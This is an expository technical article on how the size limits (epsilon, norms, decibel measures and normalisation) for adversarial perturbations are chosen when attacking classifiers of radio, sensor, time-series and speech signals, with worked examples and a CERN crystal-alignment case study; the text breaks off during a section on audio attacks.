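# Limits on the size of adversarial perturbations in radio, sensor and other non-image signals

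## Adversarial examples, digitised signals and the question of who is looking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a familiar example, an attacker adds a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon. The same kind of attack works on inputs other than images. Models now classify radio transmissions, spoken commands, heart traces, machine vibrations and pressure readings from industrial plants, and anyone who can add to such a signal can try to mislead the model.

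Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and δ the perturbation, meaning the values that the attacker adds. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the perturbation δ. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures that size as a single number, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Some limit is necessary because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position*, swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier. For images, researchers have mostly justified their choice of ε by arguing that a person would not see the change. That argument does not apply to many other signals, such as raw radio samples, because hardly anyone looks at them.

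### Measuring and computing a perturbation

Most limits on perturbation size use one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount, while an L2 limit applies to the combined change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate on a few.

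L∞ and L2 limits can be compared on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values each. Changing every value by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5. For a sampled signal, the square of the L2 norm divided by the number of samples is the perturbation's mean power, so the power ratios common in radio work are another way of expressing L2 limits.

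Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to compute a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, the number that training lowers, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input value, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full ε in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these small changes add up to a shift of εmn in the output, which grows with n even though the L∞ norm stays at ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent.

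Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essence as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where L is again the loss, α is a step size smaller than the budget, and Π puts any result that has left the allowed region back inside it. For an L∞ budget, Π simply clips each value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also turned the attack into a defence, adversarial training, which picks the θ that minimises the average loss after the worst allowed δ. The budget thus shapes the defended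 model as well as the attack.

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that works on most inputs. It must satisfy ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, where ξ is the budget, and change the model's answer on at least a share 1 − δ of the images, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current v fails on one, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that moves that image across the model's decision boundary, then projects v back inside the budget. With an L∞ budget of 10 on pixel values that run up to 255, they computed a separate v for each of six networks. Each v changed its own network's answers on between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of images not used to compute it. On the other five networks, the same vectors changed the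 answers on roughly 39 to 74 percent.

Universality matters more for signals than for stored pictures, because an attacker on a live signal cannot record it, compute δ and then add δ to a signal that has already passed. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023) built a universal perturbation for two kinds of data. One was one-word speech commands, and the other was the unintended electrical emissions of 20 household devices, such as an alarm clock and a table fan. They trained the perturbation under random time shifts so that an attacker could play it in a loop without aligning it to the signal. With the signal ten times as powerful as the perturbation, it overturned between 70 and 73 percent of the correct answers on the device emissions, whatever the shift. On speech the figure was roughly 30 to 37 percent, and a version trained without the shifts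 dropped from 35 percent to under 15 when the timing was off. These attacks had access to the model and added the perturbation digitally. A listener could notice the perturbation in speech, but nobody listens to the devices' electrical emissions.

### Where 8/255 comes from

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, or 3.1 percent of the full-scale range, which is the span from the smallest to the largest value the format can record. This budget is still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, using budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28 percent of images correctly under attack at 8/255.

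The standard image budget is already a fraction of the pixel range, so allowing an attacker 3 percent of a pressure sensor's span keeps the same form of limit. The reason for choosing 3 percent may not carry over.

Goodfellow and colleagues began with an argument about precision that does not depend on human eyesight. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. The same argument holds for any sensor with limited precision. The panda perturbation is smaller than one step of the pixel range, and a standard 8-bit file could not store it, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. But precision does not justify a change of eight steps, and the case for changes between one step and eight rests entirely on human vision. For their much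 larger budget on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity between images". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked budgets at which the change was nearly invisible, about 4 percent of the average norm of an image.

On a pressure sensor that reads from 0 to 100 bar, 8/255 of the range is 3.1 bar. A change of that size could be a normal fluctuation or an emergency, depending on the plant, and the limits of human eyesight don't help to determine which.

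### From a physical quantity to a number

A signal reaches a model through a chain of hardware. A sensor, such as a microphone, an antenna or an accelerometer, turns a physical quantity into an often weak voltage, which an amplifier enlarges. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular instants and records each measurement as a whole number.

*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) models the last stage as an N-bit converter that can output 2ᴺ different values and covers voltages from Vmin to Vmax. The quantisation step, the smallest difference it can record, is (Vmax − Vmin)/2ᴺ, and rounding puts a reading off by at most half a step. A 12-bit converter that covers 0 to 3.3 volts has a step of about 0.8 millivolts. The image budget of 8/255 is only a handful of steps in a photograph,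 but applied to this converter's range it is 104 millivolts, or roughly 128 steps. At 16 bits it is more than 2,000 steps.

The other lower limit is the noise floor, the level of random noise without any signal or attack. If the noise spans several quantisation steps, it hides a one-step change, however many bits the converter has. Giechaskiel and colleagues include both limits in their definition of a successful attack. An attacker disturbs a system only if the digitised reading differs from the true value by more than the rounding error plus an allowance for noise, and does so too often for chance to explain. They also cap the attacker's signal at a peak voltage. This cap is an L∞ budget in volts, applied before the converter, and does not depend on anyone's perception.

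Engineers usually compare levels in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. A power ratio P₁/P₂ is 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂) decibels. Ten times the power is 10 dB, four times is about 6 dB, and a hundredth is −20 dB. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so an amplitude ratio A₁/A₂ is 20 log₁₀(A₁/A₂) decibels. A change in amplitude of 8/255 of full scale is about 30 dB below full scale. If the signal fills only a tenth of the range, the same change is about 10 dB below the signal's own span, so it matters a good deal which range the budget refers to.

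A radio receiver typically records two numbers at each instant, an in-phase value I and a quadrature value Q, together called an IQ sample. Each pair marks a point in a plane. The point's distance from the centre, √(I² + Q²), is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the wave's phase. An L∞ budget of ε on I and Q lets the attacker move the point anywhere within a square, up to 1.41ε towards a corner but only ε along an axis. The receiver's phase reference is often arbitrary, in which case the directions of the corners and axes have no physical meaning. An L2 budget on each pair lets the attacker move the point equally far in every direction.

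The term "dynamic range" means different things in attack papers and in engineering. In attack papers it usually means the span of values a signal can take, as when Goodfellow and colleagues write of 1/255 of the dynamic range and Elsayed and colleagues of the "pixel dynamic range". In engineering it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest usable level, in decibels. An ideal converter gains about 6 dB of dynamic range per bit, which gives 48 dB at 8 bits and 96 dB at 16. "Three percent of the dynamic range" is therefore a definite voltage in the first sense but close to meaningless in the second.

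### Does the change have to be imperceptible?

The term "adversarial example" has never been used consistently. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), a paper on models that classify rows of a table, compares early definitions that require an imperceptible change, or at least closeness to a natural input, with later attacks that paste a visible patch onto a picture.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", argues against defining it by imperceptibility. He prefers to define it as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. One of his examples is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took because the odd setting might fool a classifier. He did not make it by slightly changing another image. He measures mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human judgement, since people make mistakes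 too.

Elsayed and colleagues take the same position and add that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for a human being, because changing what a person sees is by definition perceptible. They then made adversarial images for humans and showed them to 38 people, each image for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds. The perturbations were 32 out of 255 levels, large enough to notice on the screen, and they shifted people's answers. As a control, the experimenters used the same patterns upside down, to test whether the shift came merely from a loss of image quality.

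If smallness is not part of the definition, it has to come from the threat model, the description of what a particular attacker wants and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, with Goodfellow among the authors, asked which real attacker the usual rule describes. In well over fifty defence papers they found much the same game: the attacker receives a random input and can change it by at most ε in some norm. They then sorted the options of real attackers into five groups, according to whether the input

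- must be indistinguishable from a given original,
- must keep the content of a given original,
- must merely look or sound unsuspicious,
- must carry some content or payload of the attacker's choice, or
- faces no constraint at all.

Gilmer and colleagues could think of plausible cases for every group except the first. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers are on his side. A malware author needs a program that still runs. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. An attacker can even submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a less restricted attack on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left the digit legible, and the model got every image wrong.

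Defenders of the small-perturbation rule have a good reply, which is that it keeps labels correct. Counting a model's errors requires correct labels, and people cannot label every input that an attack program produces. A small enough change leaves the true label as it was, so the original's label can be reused. Goodfellow calls the norm ball, the set of inputs within ε of an original, a "toy game", but defends it for this reason. He would make ε as large as the label allows, and considers it a common misconception that perturbations should be imperceptible. *RobustBench* (2020), the leaderboard that supplied Bunzel's models, uses thresholds chosen so that the label should stay the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the rule matches real threats poorly, but values its precision and argues that a model which fails even this test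 will almost certainly fail harder ones. Rando and colleagues likewise call it a necessary but insufficient condition that let researchers compare methods numerically.

The assumption that small perturbations leave labels correct can be tested, and it does not always hold. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two changes to an ImageNet picture with equal L2 norms, one invisible and the other altering what the picture shows. Covering up a small object takes only a small L2 change. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the 8/255 budget. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 test images, and they judged that 727 of those no longer fitted their labels. They estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked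 set at about 90 percent. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4. Attacks on an unusually robust model also tend to produce more meaningful changes, so the share of invalid labels could well be lower for other models. Even so, 8/255 seems closer than is commonly assumed to the limit beyond which labels become unreliable.

For many signals the reply meets a different difficulty, because no perturbation can change the correct label. The label of a photograph depends on what the photograph shows, so a large enough change destroys it, and that gives ε a ceiling. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme by which a radio signal carries its bits, and the right answer is the scheme the transmitter used, however much energy is added afterwards. Similarly, editing the vibration trace of a cracked bearing does not change the fact that the bearing is cracked. The label stays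 the same even if the perturbation drowns the signal completely, but an error at that point reveals very little about the model. The ceiling has to come from the attacker's equipment, as with the peak voltage of Giechaskiel and colleagues, or from an observer whom the attacker must not alert.

As with images, that observer can be a person, such as a listener hearing speech or a cardiologist reading a heart trace. In a radio link, it can be the intended receiver, which must still decode the message and will show a fault if too many bits are wrong. It can also be a statistical test that compares incoming samples with the expected noise and signal, and can detect regularities that a person would miss. In a factory or power station, it is often a process monitor, software that checks each reading against the plant's other sensors and recent history. The monitor may flag a steady drift too slight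 to see on an operator's chart but miss a much larger change that moves all the related readings together.

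## Setting the budget as a fraction of the signal's range

The simplest way to carry the image rule over to another signal is to replace the range of pixel values with the range of that signal:

ε = α(x_max − x_min).

Here α is a fraction, such as 0.01, and x_max and x_min are the ends of the range. The attacker may change each sample by up to ε in either direction, so the bound is an L∞ limit. Because α has no unit, the same 1 percent can apply to signals measured in volts, bars or degrees. Researchers must still choose which range to use, and the possible ranges for a single recording can differ by a factor of a hundred.

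The ends of the range often do a second job. After adding the perturbation, an attack program clips the result to valid values:

x′ᵢ = min(x_max, max(x_min, xᵢ + δᵢ)).

A gauge that reads from 0 to 100 bar never outputs 101 bar, so a model's failure on a reading of 101 bar would not occur in use. Clipping perturbed readings to the gauge's range removes such values. If the original signal was valid, clipping never enlarges a perturbation, because it moves each out-of-range value back towards the original. It also makes the budget asymmetric near the ends of the range. With ε = 3 bar, a reading of 99 bar can fall by 3 bar but rise by only 1 bar.

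The budget and the range of valid values are separate conditions, even when both are calculated from the same two numbers. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, imposes both and adds a third. Each altered pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, each may change by no more than its own cap Eᵢ, and the average absolute change over the whole image must not exceed 4/255. On a machine with several sensors, individual caps could give each channel its own limit, while the limit on the average would stop the attacker from reaching every cap at once.

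### Four ranges for one accelerometer

Take an accelerometer that measures up to 2 g in either direction along three axes, where g is the acceleration of free fall. Its full-scale range is 4 g, and at rest its readings fluctuate by about 0.005 g. Someone bolts it to a machine whose hum appears on one horizontal axis as a sine wave, 0.04 g from trough to crest. The hum therefore uses one hundredth of full scale. Suppose also that, over the whole dataset, the horizontal axes stay between −0.2 and 0.2 g, while the vertical axis, which registers gravity as well, stays between 0.7 and 1.3 g. The figures are invented. A budget of 1 percent then has four possible values:

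| Range taken from | Span | 1% budget | Budget ÷ resting noise | PSR against the hum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This recording | 0.04 g | 0.0004 g | 0.08 | −31 dB |
| This channel, all recordings | 0.4 g | 0.004 g | 0.8 | −11 dB |
| The whole dataset, all channels | 1.5 g | 0.015 g | 3 | +0.5 dB |
| The sensor's full scale | 4 g | 0.04 g | 8 | +9 dB |

The last column gives the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the perturbation's power divided by the signal's, for an attacker who changes every sample by the full ε. A sine wave of amplitude A has a mean power of A²/2, so the hum, with an amplitude of 0.02 g, has a power of 0.0002 g². A perturbation of ±0.04 g has a power of 0.0016 g², which makes the PSR 8, or about 9 dB.

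A budget of 1 percent of full scale therefore allows a perturbation as large as the hum's entire swing, so the attacker could replace the hum with any other waveform of the same height. The full-scale range still has advantages. It is printed on the sensor's datasheet, it does not depend on which data were collected, and the attacker can know it in advance. But many accelerometers let the operator choose between several ranges, and the budget changes with that setting. Switching this accelerometer to ±16 g would raise the budget from 0.04 to 0.32 g, even though the machine and the attacker were the same.

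Taking the range from the single recording avoids hiding weak signals under the perturbation, because the budget shrinks along with them, but here it shrinks too far. A change of 0.0004 g is about a twelfth of the resting noise and less than half a step of a 12-bit converter with this range, so the converter may well round it away. A flat trace gets no budget. The method is also hard to apply to a live signal, because the attacker learns the recording's minimum and maximum only once the recording ends.

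Using one range for the whole dataset makes sense only if all channels share a unit and a typical size. In the example they share a unit, but most of the 1.5 g span comes from gravity, a constant that is of no use to a vibration model. A common ε is even harder to interpret when the units differ. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a model that recognises physical activities from 22 channels of body motion and vital signs, using a single ε between 0 and 1 for all of them. They found that precision fell below the baseline for every data transformation they tried once ε passed 0.68. That threshold has a physical meaning only if the scaling of each channel is known. They also name the L∞ norm but describe ε as a limit on the sum of all changes, which is a far stricter rule when a signal has thousands of samples.

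A separate range for each channel solves the problem of units, and programmers often adopt it unintentionally when they rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) scales each network traffic feature by its range in the training data, so ε = 0.05 is a change of 0.05 in a yes-or-no flag and of several thousand bytes in a byte count. The paper describes budgets below 0.15 as plausible for most traffic statistics and uses 0.30 to 0.50 to explore upper limits. Even a budget of 0.05 is odd for a flag, because a flag is either 0 or 1 and an attacker can only leave it unchanged or change it by the full range.

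### One bad reading

A range computed from data depends on the two most extreme values. Suppose a pressure gauge produces 10,000 readings between 4 and 6 bar, and then a loose wire causes one reading of 100. The range grows from 2 to 96 bar, so a 1 percent budget becomes 48 times larger, rising from 0.02 to 0.96 bar, almost half the gauge's normal span. Using the range between, for example, the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles fixes this case but also cuts off genuine extremes, which in a plant may be the readings that matter most.

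Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, scaled accelerometer data to the range −1 to 1, partly because this method does not reduce the importance of outliers. That is reasonable for a classifier's input, but it also makes the budget depend on those outliers. The researchers set ε to 0.5, a quarter of the range, and tested whether an attack computed on one model would also fool others. The inputs for this comparison were 45 statistics calculated from each 2.56-second window of movement. On data from 30 people, an iterated form of FGSM computed on a neural network also fooled five other kinds of model in 84 to 90 percent of cases. A different attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, fooled the original network every time but the other models in only 7 to 44 percent of cases. The first attack's large budget probably accounts for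 much of that difference.

It is also hard to say what wrist movement would change a statistic by a quarter of its range. If the 45 statistics include both a minimum and a mean, for example, the attack can push the minimum above the mean, which is impossible in an accelerometer trace.

### The bounds that attack software asks for

Foolbox, a widely used Python library of adversarial attacks, requires users to specify the lowest and highest valid input values for every model and has no default for them. The library was first developed mainly for images, and the documentation of an older version describes these bounds as limits on pixel values, "usually (0, 1) or (0, 255)". That version also multiplied gradients by the difference between the bounds, so an FGSM budget of ε = 0.1 meant 10 percent of the declared range, whatever the unit. A user who entered ±16 g for an accelerometer set to ±2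 g would have made the perturbation eight times larger with the same ε.

Declared bounds can also distort the measured size of a perturbation. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.utils.distances* divides the difference between two inputs by the declared range before averaging it. The mistaken ±16 g would therefore make a perturbation appear eight times smaller than it is. Repeating an experiment on sensor data requires the bounds as well as ε.

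The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another Python library, accepts either one pair of limits for all features or an array with a separate pair for each. The array is safer for mixed sensors. If a model receives pressures from 0 to 100 bar and temperatures from −40 to 125 °C, a single pair has to run from −40 to 125 to cover both, and clipping would then allow a pressure of −40 bar.

Some signals, such as acceleration, have no natural bounds. The sensor has limits, but they no longer apply directly once software has filtered a trace or divided it by its standard deviation. Infinite bounds would turn clipping off, but a fraction of an infinite range is useless as a budget. Bounds taken from the training data are finite, but a later, genuine signal can exceed them, and clipping then alters that signal before any perturbation is added.

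Limits can also come from knowledge of the subject. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a model that predicts death within four years from health-survey answers, and filtered the altered answers through 247 medical rules. One rule caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, 150 for those aged 60 to 79, and 160 for those 80 and over. Survey answers are not a sensor signal, but the example shows how such limits can be too strict. Many real patients exceed these caps, which are closer to targets for well-controlled blood pressure than to the limits of the human body. The rule therefore excludes some of the people for whom predicting mortality matters most.

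### Standard deviation and variance

A budget can avoid the extremes altogether by using the standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square distance of the samples from their mean:

ε = kσ.

The loose wire, which produced one faulty sample among 10,000, multiplied the range by 48 but only about doubles the standard deviation if the ordinary readings have a σ of 0.5 bar.

Converting a budget from a fraction of the range to a multiple of the standard deviation σ requires knowing the shape of the signal. The range of a sine wave is 2.8σ, so 1 percent of the range is 0.028σ. Gaussian noise has no fixed ratio, because a longer recording includes rarer extremes. Its range is typically about 6.5σ in a thousand samples and 9.7σ in a million, so a budget of 1 percent of the range grows by about half between those lengths, while a budget in standard deviations stays the same. Setting ε = kσ also keeps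 the PSR at or below k², because σ² is the signal's power after subtracting the mean.

The variance, σ², looks like an equally good scale and is not. Its unit is the square of the signal's unit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, nevertheless set the budget for their attacks with it. Time-series foundation models are forecasting models that developers train on large collections of data from many fields, so that they can predict a new series without further training. The study limits both the number of samples that the attacker may change and the size of each change:

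‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε*, with ε* = ε · var(x).

L is the length of the input, ‖δ‖₀ is the number of changed samples, and r is the share of samples the attacker may change. The main tests use values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both r and ε.

Taken literally, a budget of ε times the variance depends on the unit of measurement, although Zhang and colleagues introduced the variance to make budgets consistent between series of different scales. For example, a temperature series with a standard deviation of 5 °C has a variance of 25, so with ε = 0.25 the budget is 6.25 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same series has a standard deviation of 9 and a variance of 81, which gives a budget of 20.25 °F, or 11.25 °C, so the change of unit alone adds 5 °C. In general, the budget is ε·σ standard deviations, where σ is the numerical value of the standard deviation in the chosen unit. A series with a large σ therefore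 gets a very large budget, and one with a small σ gets almost none.

The problem disappears if every series is first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, because its variance is then also 1. Zhang and colleagues describe adding the perturbations to raw inputs, but their settings seem to fit rescaled data better. Their PGD attack takes 300 steps of 0.05, which can move a value by at most 15 unless the steps scale with the series. One dataset records daily births in the United States, which number roughly ten thousand, and a change of 15 births could hardly have multiplied a model's forecast error thirtyfold, as the attack did. If the budgets are in effect measured in standard deviations, they range from 0.25 to 1. A perturbation that moves every sample by one standard deviation has as much power as the signal's own variation, which is large for a perturbation described as "minimal".

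The study tested six models on eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and sales, with 128 past values as the input. It measured the rise in forecast error relative to the error without an attack, averaged over all sixteen combinations of r and ε. TimesFM did far worse than the other models, with PGD raising its error by 15 to 49 times the original level, depending on the dataset. For the three other models open to this attack (TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai), the increase was between 4 and 163 percent. The remaining two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete categories, which rules out an ordinary gradient attack.

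Zhang and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients and instead tries one change after another, keeping those that help. It was much weaker than PGD against TimesFM, where the error rose by one to four times its original level. Against TimeMoE, it was stronger than PGD on all eight datasets. TimeMoE passes each input through only some of its parts, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this disrupts the gradients. Its good result under PGD is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. UniTS was the most robust, with its error rising by at most 23 percent under SimBA.

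The attack's effect also depended on which samples it changed. Forecasts were most sensitive to the samples just before the forecast period, so by default the attack altered the last part of the input. A longer input improved ordinary forecasts but gave the attacker more samples to change. With half of the samples open to attack, increasing the input from 128 to 512 past values raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. A fixed L∞ budget does not reflect this effect of input length. The unit of ε* does not affect comparisons between models on the same dataset, since every model faced the same budget, but comparisons between datasets depend on whether the series had been rescaled.

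### Signal space and normalised space

For most models, software first subtracts a mean from the recorded values and divides the result by a standard deviation. A budget can therefore apply either to the recorded values (signal space) or to the numbers the model receives (normalised space). How much this choice matters depends on where the mean and standard deviation come from.

In the simpler case, the normalisation values are constants computed once from the training data. Foolbox's example script *single attack pytorch resnet18* shows the usual arrangement for images. It applies the bounds of 0 and 1 to the original pixel values and supplies the constants separately as preprocessing, including standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three colours. A budget of 8/255 in signal space becomes about 0.14 in normalised space for each colour. Because the three standard deviations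 are nearly equal, confusing the two spaces changes the size of the attack by a factor of more than four but hardly changes the relative budgets of the colours. Sensor channels can have very different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1 g on one channel and 20 °C on another, a normalised budget of 0.1 means 0.01 g and 2 °C. The conversion still works in both directions, because every change in normalised space corresponds to exactly one change in the signal.

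This no longer holds when the software computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each window of data. For example, a window of three readings, 1, 2 and 3, normalises to about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker working in normalised space raises the middle value to 0.1, the mean is no longer 0, so no signal could normalise to these three values. Normalising them again gives −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19. This removes a third of the intended change and shifts the other two values, so the attack may no longer work.

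Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, prove that for every budget above zero and every window that is not constant, the L∞ ball around the normalised window contains points that no signal can produce. A valid normalised window has to satisfy two equations, one for its mean and one for its standard deviation, so the valid windows form a thin surface inside the ball, and nearly every point in the ball is invalid. Conversely, adding 10 bar to every reading in a window exceeds any sensible budget in signal space but leaves the model's input unchanged.

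### Aligning crystals at the Large Hadron Collider

Fink and colleagues studied a system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Particles that stray from the beam of its Large Hadron Collider can damage the machine or heat its superconducting magnets until they stop superconducting. Bent crystals steer these particles into an absorber, but only if each crystal sits at almost exactly the right angle. To find the angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses, one next to the crystal and the other at the absorber. At the right angle, losses fall at the first and peak sharply at the second, an effect known as channelling. A neural network classifies sliding windows of the two signals as channelling, no channelling, or a shallower effect that operators do not want.

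Fink and colleagues use adversarial attacks to search for the worst case of ordinary disturbances, so they could base the budget on measured noise instead of guessing what an attacker might do. A false "channelling" result can cause the angle search to stop at a poor value, and a missed one requires an extra scan.

They distinguish two sources of disturbance. The electronics add noise to each monitor independently. Fluctuations in the beam, in contrast, affect both monitors together. The perturbation at time t on channel c therefore has two parts:

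δ(t, c) = ε_com(c) · u_com(t) + ε_ind(c) · u_ind(t, c).

The attacker can choose any values of u between −1 and 1. The shared part, u_com, has no channel index, so it pushes both monitors in the same direction. The budgets are fractions of each channel's standard deviation within the window. Fink and colleagues used recordings of normal operation to set them at 0.10 for the shared part and 0.02 for the independent part, which they consider a cautious upper limit on plausible fluctuations.

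No single value can therefore change by more than 0.12 standard deviations, but the rule is much stricter than an L∞ budget of 0.12. At any instant, the perturbations on the two channels can differ by at most 0.04 standard deviations, whereas the L∞ budget would allow a difference of 0.24. The rule permits fewer than a third of the pairs of changes that the L∞ budget permits at one instant.

Tying the noise to each window's standard deviation is convenient, but it suits beam fluctuations, which grow with the signal, better than electronic noise, which probably does not. A window with a tall peak has a large standard deviation and so gets a large budget. In a flat window, where noise makes up most of the variation, the budget falls to a small fraction of the noise.

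Standard attack libraries take a single ε and perturb the model's input directly. To work around this, Fink and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network, so that the library changes only the variables u, with an ordinary L∞ limit of 1. The layer turns u into a perturbation, adds it to the recorded signal, normalises the result and pads it with zeros to the network's input length of 630 samples. Every step is differentiable, so PGD can use the gradient of the network's output with respect to u. Each value of u that PGD tries corresponds to a possible signal.

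They then measured how much these precautions matter. Without an attack, the network classified 93.9 percent of 296 test windows correctly. Under the structured budget, the PGD attack in Foolbox left 79.4 percent correct and the one in ART left 83.8 percent. The attack settings were the same, so several points of apparent robustness came from the choice of library. (PGD can miss an adversarial example that exists, so both figures are upper limits.)

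Fink and colleagues next removed the precautions one at a time, using ART. Measured robust accuracy was 77.7 percent when the attack treated the window's mean and standard deviation as fixed. It was 71.6 percent when the normalisation was handled properly but the attack could also alter the zeros used as padding. They then passed the supposed adversarial examples through the real processing chain and discarded those that broke the rules or no longer fooled the network. This raised the first figure to 86.8 percent and the second to 91.9 percent.

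For a naive attack with one global L∞ budget of 0.12 applied directly to the normalised input, Foolbox reported a robust accuracy of 9.5 percent. After the same check, the figure was 76.7 percent, because most of the apparent successes relied on inputs that the network would never receive. A version of the attack that preserved the padding and renormalised its results left 66.9 percent correct, both in Foolbox's report and after the check. This is well below 79.4 percent, probably because a global budget lets the attack push the two monitors in opposite directions, which beam fluctuations do not do.

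Fink and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished network with adversarial training. The share of test windows that it classified correctly changed as follows:

| Budget, shared + independent (standard deviations) | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 + 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 18.6 percent, which is a difference in percentage points at the largest budget, twice what Fink and colleagues consider plausible. At their estimate of the noise, the gain is 6.8 points, or 20 of the 296 windows. Without an attack, the gain is one window, so the safest conclusion is that fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The table also shows how much the results depend on the noise estimate. If the real fluctuations were twice as large as estimated,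 the original network's worst-case accuracy would drop from 79 to 39 percent.

In practice, operators follow the network's output over a whole scan, so an error in one window is unlikely to mislead them. Successive windows overlap almost entirely, and a perturbation that changes the classification of one window must still work when the window moves forward by one sample. Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation across sixteen consecutive windows of one recorded scan, with the same limit on each value as before. It lowered the network's confidence in channelling throughout that stretch and changed the classification to the shallower effect, while the probabilities still rose and fell smoothly, as an operator would expect. They showed this on only one trace, and how often such a run of errors is possible remains an open question.

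## Signals that people hear or read: speech, heart and brain recordings

Because people listen to speech and doctors read heart and brain recordings, researchers can test directly whether a small amplitude keeps people from noticing a perturbation. Several groups have asked listeners whether they heard noise or asked clinicians to pick out the altered traces.

### Measuring a perturbation by its loudest sample

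Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They had full access to the model and wanted it to transcribe a recording as a phrase of their choice. To measure the perturbation, they compared its peak with the peak of the recording:

dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 log₁₀|xᵢ|, dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x).

Their formula omits the absolute value, which it needs because audio samples can be negative. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) adds it. The measure depends only on the loudest sample of each waveform, so a limit on dBₓ(δ) is an L∞ budget that scales with the recording's peak. At −20 dB, the perturbation may reach a tenth of that peak, or 5 percent of the waveform's range if it swings equally far in both directions.

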